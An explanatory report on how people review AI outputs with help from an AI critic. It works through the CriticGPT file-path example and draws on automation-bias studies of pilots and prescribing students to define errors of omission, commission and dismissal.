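# Errors of omission and commission when people review AI outputs with an AI critic's help

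## How an AI critic helps a person review an answer

In critique-assisted review, a person (the reviewer) judges a language model's answer with the help of a critique written by a second AI model (the critic). The answer may be a summary, a program or a factual sentence. The critique consists of one or more flags, each a claim that some particular thing is wrong with the answer. A good critic points out flaws that the reviewer would have overlooked. But critics also make mistakes, which can lead the reviewer to miss a real flaw that the critic did not flag, or to endorse a flag that reports a flaw the answer does not have.

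### Why people judge AI answers, and why they need help

Developers use human judgments of AI answers both to train models and to measure them. The main training method that relies on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF uses human preferences, which Lambert describes as the substitute in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People see two or more answers to the same request and mark which is better. The developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and then adjusts the language model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Similar comparisons also measure finished models. On Arena, a popular public benchmark, visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one or declare a tie.

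Developers also train on preferences from AI models, and on automatic checks where a task has a right answer. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Still, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes AI oversight as ultimately resting on human judgment.

If reviewers regularly overlook some kind of flaw, a reward model trained on their judgments learns to score answers with that flaw highly, and training then makes the AI produce more of them.

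Reviewers miss flaws in AI answers, and the job is getting harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler, and the people who compared its answers had more trouble spotting them. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three paid raters. The committees were right on 62.5% of them, compared with 65.3% for an AI model working alone. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that models do poorly on, so these figures don't show how people and models compare on everyday requests. Still, the committees were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, which is a reason to help people judge rather than replace them.

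Reviewers also have a lot of material to check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that human review had become the bottleneck.

### Checking a flaw and finding one

A critic can help only if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who trained language models to criticize summaries, illustrate this assumption with an example from programming, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Anthropic describes a case that fits, in which an engineer proposed a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The failure was easy to miss but "obvious once pointed out", and the engineer admitted afterwards that they would not have caught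 it alone.

RLHF already depends on a related assumption, that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Jan Leike defends this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify. Leike also lists exceptions. Anyone can write their own signature, but it is difficult to tell whether a signature is genuine. An answer designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than an honest one. If a reviewer is afraid to run a suspect program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

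There are fewer direct tests on people than arguments about whether critiques help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. In one stage participants answered from scratch, in the next they first read two other people's worked answers, and in a further stage they also read two critiques of those answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three stages, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

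This result supports the assumption only mildly. Participants at the later stages were building on other people's work, and a fair comparison has to count that work too. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared majority votes that used roughly the same total effort. In that comparison, the mathematics figures were 82%, 87% and 91%, and the total gain on a civil-service exam shrank to about two points. Also, no one in the experiment did quite what a reviewer does, which is to check a claim that a particular line contains a particular error.

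### One review from start to finish

OpenAI published an example from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the company trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. The request was for a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". The task comes from an experiment on programmers in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), where only 12% of the participants with an AI assistant solved it securely, compared with 29% of those without one. The assistant's code often checked only whether the path began with "/safedir".

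ChatGPT's answer is a little more careful. It converts the path to a standard absolute form with abspath(), then uses startswith() to test whether the result begins with "/safedir". If it does, the code opens the file. Otherwise, it raises an error.

CriticGPT's critique quotes the line that contains startswith() and attaches a comment to it. According to the comment the test is insecure, because users could get round it with symbolic links or with directories that have similar names, and the function commonpath() would be a better basis. (A symbolic link is an entry in the file system that points to a file somewhere else.)

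The reviewer can check this by trying a few paths:

| Path the user supplies | Path after abspath() | Does the startswith() test accept it? | Is the file really inside /safedir? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | /safedir/notes.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | /safedir_old/keys.txt | Yes | No |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | /safedir/link | Yes | No |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | No | No |

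The second and third rows confirm the flag. The error occurs because startswith() compares characters and ignores directory boundaries. The documentation of Python's *os.path* module warns that a related function, commonprefix(), is insecure for the same reason, and recommends commonpath() instead. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records the same mistake in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools.

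The reviewer also needs to check the critic's suggested fix. Using commonpath() would block "/safedir_old", but it would not handle symbolic links, because abspath() does not follow them. The program also needs realpath() to resolve those links.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) print the full critique in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It also includes an objection that the function opens files only for reading and a warning that its error messages might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstates the severity of these further issues. A sensible reviewer might delete the objection, since nobody asked for a function that writes to files, and tone down the warning.

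The reviewers in that study were contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run code and consult manuals. When they had the critic's help, the box for their critique already contained the critic's, and they could keep, edit or delete its comments or add new ones. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited or added them.

In the study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers saw up to eight critiques of a summary and clicked a button to "use" the ones they wanted, which copied the text into their own list, where they could edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. With this button, a false flag enters the review only if somebody picks it, whereas a false flag in a pre-filled box stays until somebody removes it.

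The reviewer's last step is to judge the answer. Saunders and colleagues asked their reviewers to rate each summary from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect one. RLHF uses ratings like these, or more often choices between two answers, to train the reward model. Reviewers who had CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who didn't, but McAleese and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs leads to better-trained models.

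A similar workflow has since spread from labeling training data to ordinary software engineering. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that an AI reviewer automatically checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, though it does not comment on all of them. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs. Anthropic runs a comparable system on nearly all its code changes and leaves approval to a person. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

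### Two ways to go wrong

The startswith() example can be extended to show both of the reviewer's possible errors. The two cases that follow are invented.

Suppose the program has a second bug. It opens the file inside a Python "with" block and returns it from there. Python closes the file when the block ends, so the caller receives a file it cannot read. The critic correctly flags the problem with startswith() but does not flag the closed file. The reviewer tests the flag, confirms it, lowers the rating and moves on to the next answer. This is an **error of omission** because the reviewer has missed a real flaw that the critic did not flag. The reviewer would have found it by trying once to read a file with the function.

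Now suppose the program is as ChatGPT wrote it, but the critique has an extra flag, which falsely claims that a user can escape from "/safedir" by putting ".." (which means "go up one directory") into the path. As the last row of the table shows, abspath() has already removed the ".." by the time the test runs, and the function opens the same cleaned-up path that it tested. The claim is still plausible because the trick is familiar, and Perry and colleagues looked for it when they graded their participants' programs. A reviewer who lets the flag stand commits an **error of commission**, the endorsement of a false flag.

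False flags also occur in real critiques. McAleese and colleagues print another critique, of a short encryption program, and note that at least one of its comments is a "hallucinated bug", their term for a false flag. They do not say which, and a reader without some knowledge of cryptographic libraries will struggle to work it out.

The two flags about the file path also show where the assumption that checking is easier is weakest. False flags may lack the quick test that correct ones often come with. To confirm that startswith() is unsafe, the reviewer needs one bad path that gets through. To refute the flag about "..", the reviewer has to know or look up what abspath() does, because even if one path fails, another might succeed.

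When a reviewer in RLHF misses a flaw, an error of omission, they rate the answer too high and training rewards the flaw. If they instead mark an answer down for something it does correctly, an error of commission, training discourages the correct behavior.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how often a critic creates an opening for each error. **Recall** is the share of real flaws that the critic flags. **Precision** is the share of the critic's flags that are correct. Suppose that a batch of programs contains 20 real flaws, and that the critic writes 16 flags, 12 of which are correct and concern 12 different flaws. Then

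- recall = 12 / 20 = 60%, which leaves 8 unflagged flaws that the reviewer may miss;
- precision = 12 / 16 = 75%, which leaves 4 false flags that the reviewer may endorse.

Measuring precision or recall requires somebody to know which flaws are real, and outside an experiment that person is usually another fallible reviewer. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review system's findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision, but engineers don't mark a false flag as incorrect if they wrongly accept it, so their errors of commission inflate the apparent precision. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall against issues that people had already identified, so a flaw that everybody missed does not lower measured recall. Experimenters can partly avoid these problems by planting flaws in advance, as McAleese and colleagues did when they paid contractors to insert bugs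 into code written by ChatGPT.

Even exact figures for the critic don't determine how well the reviewer performs. In the batch above, a reviewer who reads the programs independently might find several of the 8 unflagged flaws, and one who tests every flag might reject all 4 false ones. A reviewer who does neither will miss all 8 flaws and accept all 4 false flags, making 12 errors.

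## Where the distinction comes from: cockpit and prescribing aids

The distinction between omission and commission comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Pilots by then had computers that planned routes, watched the engines and warned of faults, and the industry had pushed for them largely to reduce human error. Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers also led people into new errors. They called the cause **automation bias**. Researchers still use their 1996 definition, which *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) repeats. It defines the bias as the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot with this bias uses the computer's warning,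 or the absence of one, as a mental shortcut instead of reading the instruments.

Here the aid takes the critic's place, and the bias can produce either error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes a commission error as following the aid without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. The names can mislead because they classify errors by how the aid failed rather than by what the person did. A doctor who withholds a safe medicine because of a false warning makes a commission error, even though the doctor has left something out.

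Trusting an automated aid counts as automation bias only if better information is available, so a pilot who trusts the only instrument on board isn't showing it. People also overlook things when no computer is involved, so a missed fault is evidence of the bias only if people working without one miss fewer faults of the same kind. Skitka's first experiment made that comparison.

### Skitka's simulated flights

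Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, half of them with an automated monitoring aid and half without. The screen had four parts. In one, participants used a joystick to keep their aircraft's marker lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. A second showed a map, and they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint. A third showed four gauges, and they had to press another button if a gauge went into its red zone. The fourth showed the aid's messages, which announced each event and gave the correct response.

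The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no message for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six, so it was 94% reliable for each type of failure. Skitka told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Participants could therefore have responded correctly every time by ignoring the aid and reading the instruments.

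Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and those without it missed 0.18, so the aid raised the share of missed events from 3% to 41%. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in her discussion, but her own mean implies 59%.) This measure is lenient, because she counted a miss only if the participant did not respond at all. Pressing the wrong button did not count as a miss, since it showed that the participant had at least noticed something.

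Participants followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. Skitka gives no comparison figure for the unaided group, since nobody can follow a wrong instruction that they never receive. Her totals nevertheless show roughly how well unaided participants handled the same six events:

| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
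|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

So the aid helped overall. With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, each failure of the aid lost about four times as many correct responses as each success added, and the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong about one event in five. This assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as heavily, which they may not.

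On average, the participants who made these errors underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its instructions. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Both kinds of error were more common among participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But participants answered that question after the flights, so some may just have been describing what they had done.

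The aid also did not free much attention for other work. The aided group was no better with the joystick and found the task just as difficult.

### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs who flew as pilot and copilot. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

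Skitka also showed half of the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and gave participants one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors, including how people come to make them and how to avoid them.

Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type. Neither the second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either figure. Training about the two errors cut commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 for participants who learned that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned that they must. The training had no effect on omission errors.

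It is less surprising that the second crew member didn't help, given that copilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on during the flights, to stand in for a real copilot's other duties. The experiment therefore tested a partner who was busy with something else. The training result is harder to explain. Perhaps people who know about commission errors are reminded to check whenever a message appears, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. However, the "Verify" prompt was also a reminder and had no effect, so a reminder may only work on people who understand the reason for it.

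One objection to both experiments is that the participants were students flying for course credit. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation at NASA in which automation bias persisted among two-person crews of real pilots. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wings or the tail. Pilots made many more correct decisions when an aid correctly identified where the ice was. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it also recommended what to do.

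### Prescribing with a faulty aid

Doctors have a similar aid in prescribing software, which commonly displays an alert when a medicine could harm the patient, for example by interacting with another medicine. Lyell and colleagues tested how such alerts affected 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree. Earlier studies had found automation bias elsewhere in medicine, including in computer-aided reading of mammograms, but none had looked at prescribing alerts.

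Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each case had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three. Students had to prescribe everything on the list except a medicine they believed was an error. They could consult a standard drug reference inside the program. They were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against the reference.

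The software behaved in one of three ways, and each student met all three:

- It gave no alerts, and the students knew this.
- It gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine.
- It gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one.

Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine, and a commission error if they left out the safe one. Unlike Skitka's experiment, this one measures how often people make both errors without alerts, because students who had no alerts also sometimes left out the safe medicine.

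| Error | No alerts | Correct alert | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Leaving out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without help, students prescribed the dangerous medicine about half the time, and a correct alert reduced this to one case in twelve. Lyell and colleagues count those remaining cases as omissions, but the term is an odd fit, since the students had seen a correct alert and overridden it. Some said they did so because the patient regularly took the medicine.

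Both errors became far more common when the alerts were wrong. Interrupting the students halfway through a case had no significant effect on either error, and neither did giving them longer lists of medicines. The longer lists may just not have been hard enough, since students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines on them as on the short lists.

### Raw rates and added rates

Which of the two errors was the bigger problem? The answer depends on whether one looks at the raw rate, which is how often people make the error when the aid is wrong, or at the added rate:

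added rate = error rate with a wrong aid − error rate with no aid

In the prescribing experiment, omissions were more common than commissions when the alerts were wrong (77.8% against 64.3%), though the difference was statistically significant only in the cases with an interruption. But students without alerts already missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines, so the wrong alerts added 28.7 percentage points to the omission rate. Commissions rose by 56.9 points, from 7.4%, which was about twice the increase in omissions.

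In Skitka's first experiment the commission rate is higher on both measures:

| Experiment | Omissions, raw | Commissions, raw | Omissions, added | Commissions, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights (Skitka) | 41% | 65% | 38 points | about 65 points |
| Prescribing (Lyell and colleagues) | 77.8% | 64.3% | 28.7 points | 56.9 points |

The raw commission rates are almost identical in the two experiments. The omission rates differ because problems are harder to find without an aid in the prescribing task. A needle in a red zone is easy to see, and participants without an aid missed only 3% of such events, but recognizing a dangerous combination of medicines takes knowledge or research. When problems are hard to find, people miss many of them with or without an aid, so the raw omission rate is higher and an aid can add less to it. Reviewers of AI answers also overlook many flaws on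 their own, so the prescribing figures are probably the better guide for them.

Omissions had less room to increase than commissions because students already made more of them without alerts, so each increase should be compared with the share of cases students got right without alerts. Students avoided the omission in 50.9% of cases without alerts, and wrong alerts cut that by 28.7 points, or 56%. They avoided the commission in 92.6% of cases without alerts, and wrong alerts cut that by 56.9 points, or 61%. If wrong alerts never helped anyone spot the dangerous medicine, they turned 56% and 61% of otherwise correct decisions into errors, which are nearly equal shares. The large gap between the two increases in points comes mostly from the different error rates without alerts, and is weak evidence that people resist one kind of failure better than the other.

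Estimating how many dangerous prescriptions reach patients requires the raw rate, while deciding whether to switch the alerts on requires the added rate and the benefit from correct alerts. Both are rates per opportunity, so neither gives the total number of errors. The experimenters gave participants equal numbers of missed problems and false warnings, but a real aid may produce many more of one than the other.

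In the prescribing data, whenever the software missed a dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about another medicine on the same list. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have felt that they had found the error and could stop looking. The false alert, rather than the missing one, could therefore have caused some of the added omissions.

### What the students looked up

The software recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these records to see how the alerts had changed the students' checking, leaving out the cases with interruptions.

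Students looked up the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of cases when there were no alerts, but in only 15.4% when the software gave wrong alerts. In 48.9% of the cases where a false alert appeared, they looked up the safe medicine it warned against, so the alert seems to have led them to check the wrong medicine.

Looking something up was linked to fewer errors of both kinds. When the alerts were wrong, students who did not open the relevant page made the error 83% of the time. Those who opened it had the information they needed on their screen, but still made the error 46% of the time. The percentages happened to be the same for both kinds of error.

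Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the extra errors. It probably caused some, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't be the whole story. Without alerts, students made an omission error in 35.4% of the cases where they looked up the dangerous medicine and in 57.5% of those where they did not. Suppose that wrong alerts had reduced the look-ups to 15.4% and changed nothing else. The omission rate would then have been

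0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% ≈ 54%

In these cases, the rate rose from 47.1% without alerts to 77.1% with wrong alerts, and fewer look-ups would account for about 7 of those 30 points. Students did worse with wrong alerts whether they looked things up or relied on their own knowledge. The comparison is crude, since the students who kept checking under wrong alerts may have differed from the rest. Still, the alerts seem to have affected how carefully students thought as well as what they looked up.

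### Three routes to an error of commission

Skitka had already asked why people follow a computer's wrong advice. They might never look at the evidence against it, or they might look and decide to believe the computer. To separate these explanations, she gave 70 students a written scenario in which the evidence was impossible to overlook. An aircraft's computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

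Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. She concluded that people do not discount the gauges in favor of a computer, and that people made commission errors in the simulated flights because they failed to check.

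In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, one source indicated a need to act and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students leaned toward the source that indicated a need to act, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The aid's wrong instructions in the simulated flights had always told participants to do something, so a preference for acting could explain some of the commissions. The prescribing experiment gives some reason to doubt that it explains most of them, since the false alerts there led students to withhold a medicine. However, students had to give a reason to override an alert but not to remove the medicine.

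A choice on paper also leaves out most of what happens in a cockpit. Skitka's students read both pieces of evidence, answered questions to confirm they understood them, and saw the reliability of each as a percentage. The result shows that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when the two are presented side by side, but not what they do when they come across a contradictory reading while working.

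Manzey and colleagues could observe this more directly. They had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis, and the student had to order the right repair. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of every reading each student opened. All participants had several hours of training, and the researchers explicitly warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses.

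The first experiment had 56 participants, 14 of whom worked without an aid. For the other 42, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. The aid came in three versions. One only diagnosed faults, one also listed the necessary actions, and one carried them out after the participant approved. The error rates were 43%, 50% and 36% respectively. The differences were not significant, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference.

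Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped some of the checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. This suggests that Skitka's explanation is incomplete, since it accounts only for people who skip checks.

Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect of people who see numbers that don't fit. Those who accepted it went through the readings at their usual speed, which suggests they had not noticed any conflict.

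In a second experiment with 88 participants, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it, and they had reached the error by three routes:

- **Not checking.** Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without seeing.** Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right. In fact it was much lower.
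- **Discounting.** One person had opened everything, correctly reported the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

Poor memory probably doesn't explain the second group, because only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. Still, participants in the second group may have either never taken in the nitrogen reading or taken it in and then remembered it as normal because they had just accepted a diagnosis that implied it was. With only 11 errors in total, the proportions are very uncertain, but the experiment shows that all three routes exist and suggests that deliberate discounting is rare.

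Looking without seeing is the most difficult of the three for anyone measuring how carefully people check, because a record of clicks would show these participants doing everything right. The same may be true of many of the medical students who opened the correct page of the drug reference and still made the error.

### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argue that omissions and commissions have much the same cause, even though the person gets too little from the aid in one case and something false in the other. They review research on automation bias and on complacency, which in this field means poor monitoring of an automated system by people who have other tasks to do. They conclude that the two overlap and that attention plays the central role in both.

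On this account, a person with an aid shifts attention away from the original information and relies on the aid to prompt another look. If the aid misses a problem, the person gets no prompt and makes an omission error. If the aid gives a false warning, the person attends to the warning but may not attend to the evidence, either because they don't open the readings or because they open them without taking them in. This covers the first two of Manzey's routes. Discounting fits less well, because somebody who discounts a reading has paid attention to it.

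Skitka came to a similar conclusion from her own experiments, and found it somewhat encouraging. If the trouble is that people don't look at the gauges, designers can try to make the other information as noticeable as the aid's. She thought the bias would have been very difficult to correct if people had looked and believed the computer anyway.

The prescribing experiment supports the attention account only in part. In a separate analysis of the same students, which the 2019 paper summarizes, Lyell and colleagues found that those who made omission errors had put less mental effort into the task than those who did not. They found no such difference for commission errors. The students had a single task and no time limit, so these results suggest that people will cut back on checking even when they have nothing else to do, which is usually the case for reviewers of AI answers too. Many researchers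 had believed that automation bias arises only when several tasks compete for attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's training made errors of commission rarer but did not end them, which is compatible with their claim if "prevent" means "eliminate".

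## What counts as an omission or a commission in critique-assisted review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes automation bias in terms of the same two errors. This description is precise enough for an aid that gives one message, or none, about one event. But a critique may contain a correct flag and a false one and omit a third issue, and the reviewer can handle each well or badly. The definitions therefore have to apply to one possible flaw at a time.

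### Eight outcomes for one possible flaw

The outcome depends only on whether the flaw is real, whether the critic flagged it, and whether the reviewer accepts that it exists. Reviewers accept a flaw if they leave the critic's flag in the review or write the point down themselves.

| Is the flaw real? | Did the critic flag it? | Does the reviewer accept it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct endorsement |
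| Yes | Yes | No | **Error of dismissal** |
| Yes | No | Yes | The reviewer's own find |
| Yes | No | No | **Error of omission** |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Error of commission** |
| No | Yes | No | Correct rejection |
| No | No | Yes | **False flaw of the reviewer's own** |
| No | No | No | Nothing to report |

An error of dismissal occurs when a reviewer rejects a correct flag, either after checking it badly or without checking it at all. Lyell and colleagues counted such cases as omissions, but the two errors need different remedies. A critic with higher recall might prevent an omission, but it wouldn't help with a dismissal, because the critic has already found the flaw.

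Reviewers also report flaws that aren't there when they have no critic to help them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in an AI model's moral reasoning. They reported more errors in error-free reasoning when the model's final verdict was wrong, perhaps because some took their disagreement with the verdict as a sign that the reasoning was faulty.

Two rates follow from the table:

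- miss rate = omissions / (omissions + the reviewer's own finds)
- endorsement rate = commissions / (commissions + correct rejections)

In the earlier batch of programs, the critic flagged 12 of the 20 real flaws and added 4 false flags. If the reviewer finds 3 of the 8 unflagged flaws, accepts 1 of the false flags and rejects 2 of the correct ones, the miss rate is 5/8 (62.5%) and the endorsement rate is 1/4 (25%). Seven real flaws are absent from the finished review, but only five are omissions, since the other two are the correct flags the reviewer rejected. Experimenters can't calculate a similar rate for false flaws the reviewer adds independently, because there is no limit to the number of flaws an answer doesn't have. They can only count these false flaws per answer.

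In this report, "omission" and "commission" describe what the reviewer does. Some writers use the words for flaws in the AI's output instead. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which covers AI-drafted legal documents, calls a fabricated citation an error of commission and a missing authority an error of omission. In this report's sense, a reviewer who accepts a false claim that a document left out an important case makes an error of commission, even though the claim is about something missing.

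### Errors that happen and errors that the critic causes

The table is descriptive, so anyone with a list of the real flaws and a record of the review can fill it in. Skitka defined an omission more narrowly, as missing a problem "because an automated aid fails to detect it". The word "because" adds the causal claim that the person would have noticed the problem without the aid.

A single review isn't enough to establish whether the critique changed the reviewer's judgment, because a reviewer can read an answer for the first time only once, either with the critique or without it. Experimenters therefore need a control group that reviews the same answers without the critic, and they need to assign reviewers or answers to the groups at random.

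Measuring agreement only in cases where people saw the AI's recommendation can overstate how much they relied on it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which bail hearings in a Wisconsin county came with a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and did not change the judge's error rate.

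Measuring commissions also requires a control group, because a reviewer working alone can form the same false belief a critic would suggest. For example, some unaided programmers would wrongly report that the ".." trick works against the "/safedir" function. If 10% of them did so, and 40% of reviewers shown a false flag about it accepted the flag, the flag would have raised the error rate by 30 percentage points rather than 40.

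Even with a control group, nobody can say which individual errors the critic caused. It is possible to put limits on the share. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both did in fact occur. If *a* is the error rate with a wrong aid and *u* is the rate without any aid, random assignment places this probability between

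(*a* − *u*) / *a*  and  min(*a*, 1 − *u*) / *a*

In the prescribing experiment, omissions rose from 49.1% to 77.8% and commissions from 7.4% to 64.3%. By the formula, the wrong alerts caused between 37% and 65% of the omissions made under them, and between 88% and 100% of the commissions. So a student who withheld a safe medicine after a false alert very probably did so because of the alert, while a student who prescribed the dangerous medicine might well have done so anyway.

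The upper and lower limits differ because a wrong aid may prevent some errors while causing others. If it never prevents any, the lower limit is the exact answer. That assumption is doubtful for critiques, since a false flag may lead the reviewer to a line where they notice a real bug.

A study can also compare the same reviewer's judgments before and after the critique. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) does this with AI agents. Each agent commits to a judgment and then receives a falsified finding, and it makes a commission error if it abandons a correct judgment. With people, this design shows who changed their mind, but some would have done so on a second look anyway, and committing to a judgment may make people more reluctant to give it up. The design is also nearly useless for studying omissions, because the reviewer has already searched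 the answer for errors without help by the time the critique arrives, so the critic can no longer discourage that search.

### Flags that are partly right

A critic can correctly flag an argument as flawed but give the wrong reason. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique finds the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

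Both critiques conclude that the derivation fails. Three expert raters scored the strength of each critique from 0 to 1. They gave the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.1, and all three gave the better critique a 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

A reviewer who sees only the mistaken critique and endorses it reaches the right verdict but makes two errors, accepting a false criticism and missing the real flaw. Reviewers can test whether a critique identifies the real flaw by checking whether fixing what it criticizes would also remove that flaw. Here, changing how the argument reports Aunt Dahlia's belief would not fix the derivation.

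Right verdicts with faulty reasons are common. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), programmers examined AI-written arguments about whether programs worked. They found something wrong with 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict. Such cases are also hard to score. A human expert's account of the fault matched the reference account only 26% of the time when an argument reached the right verdict for bad reasons, compared with 60% when the verdict was wrong.

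Whether an error is real is a separate question from how severe it is. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use an AI model to classify each proposed error in a mathematical solution as not real, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. They note that the boundary between minor and substantial depends on the task, since an error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in production. McAleese and colleagues likewise counted nitpicks separately from invented problems. A correct point can also be unimportant. Cooper and colleagues include a critique of an argument for approval voting that four raters scored at 0.96 or higher for correctness, but at 0.35 or lower overall.

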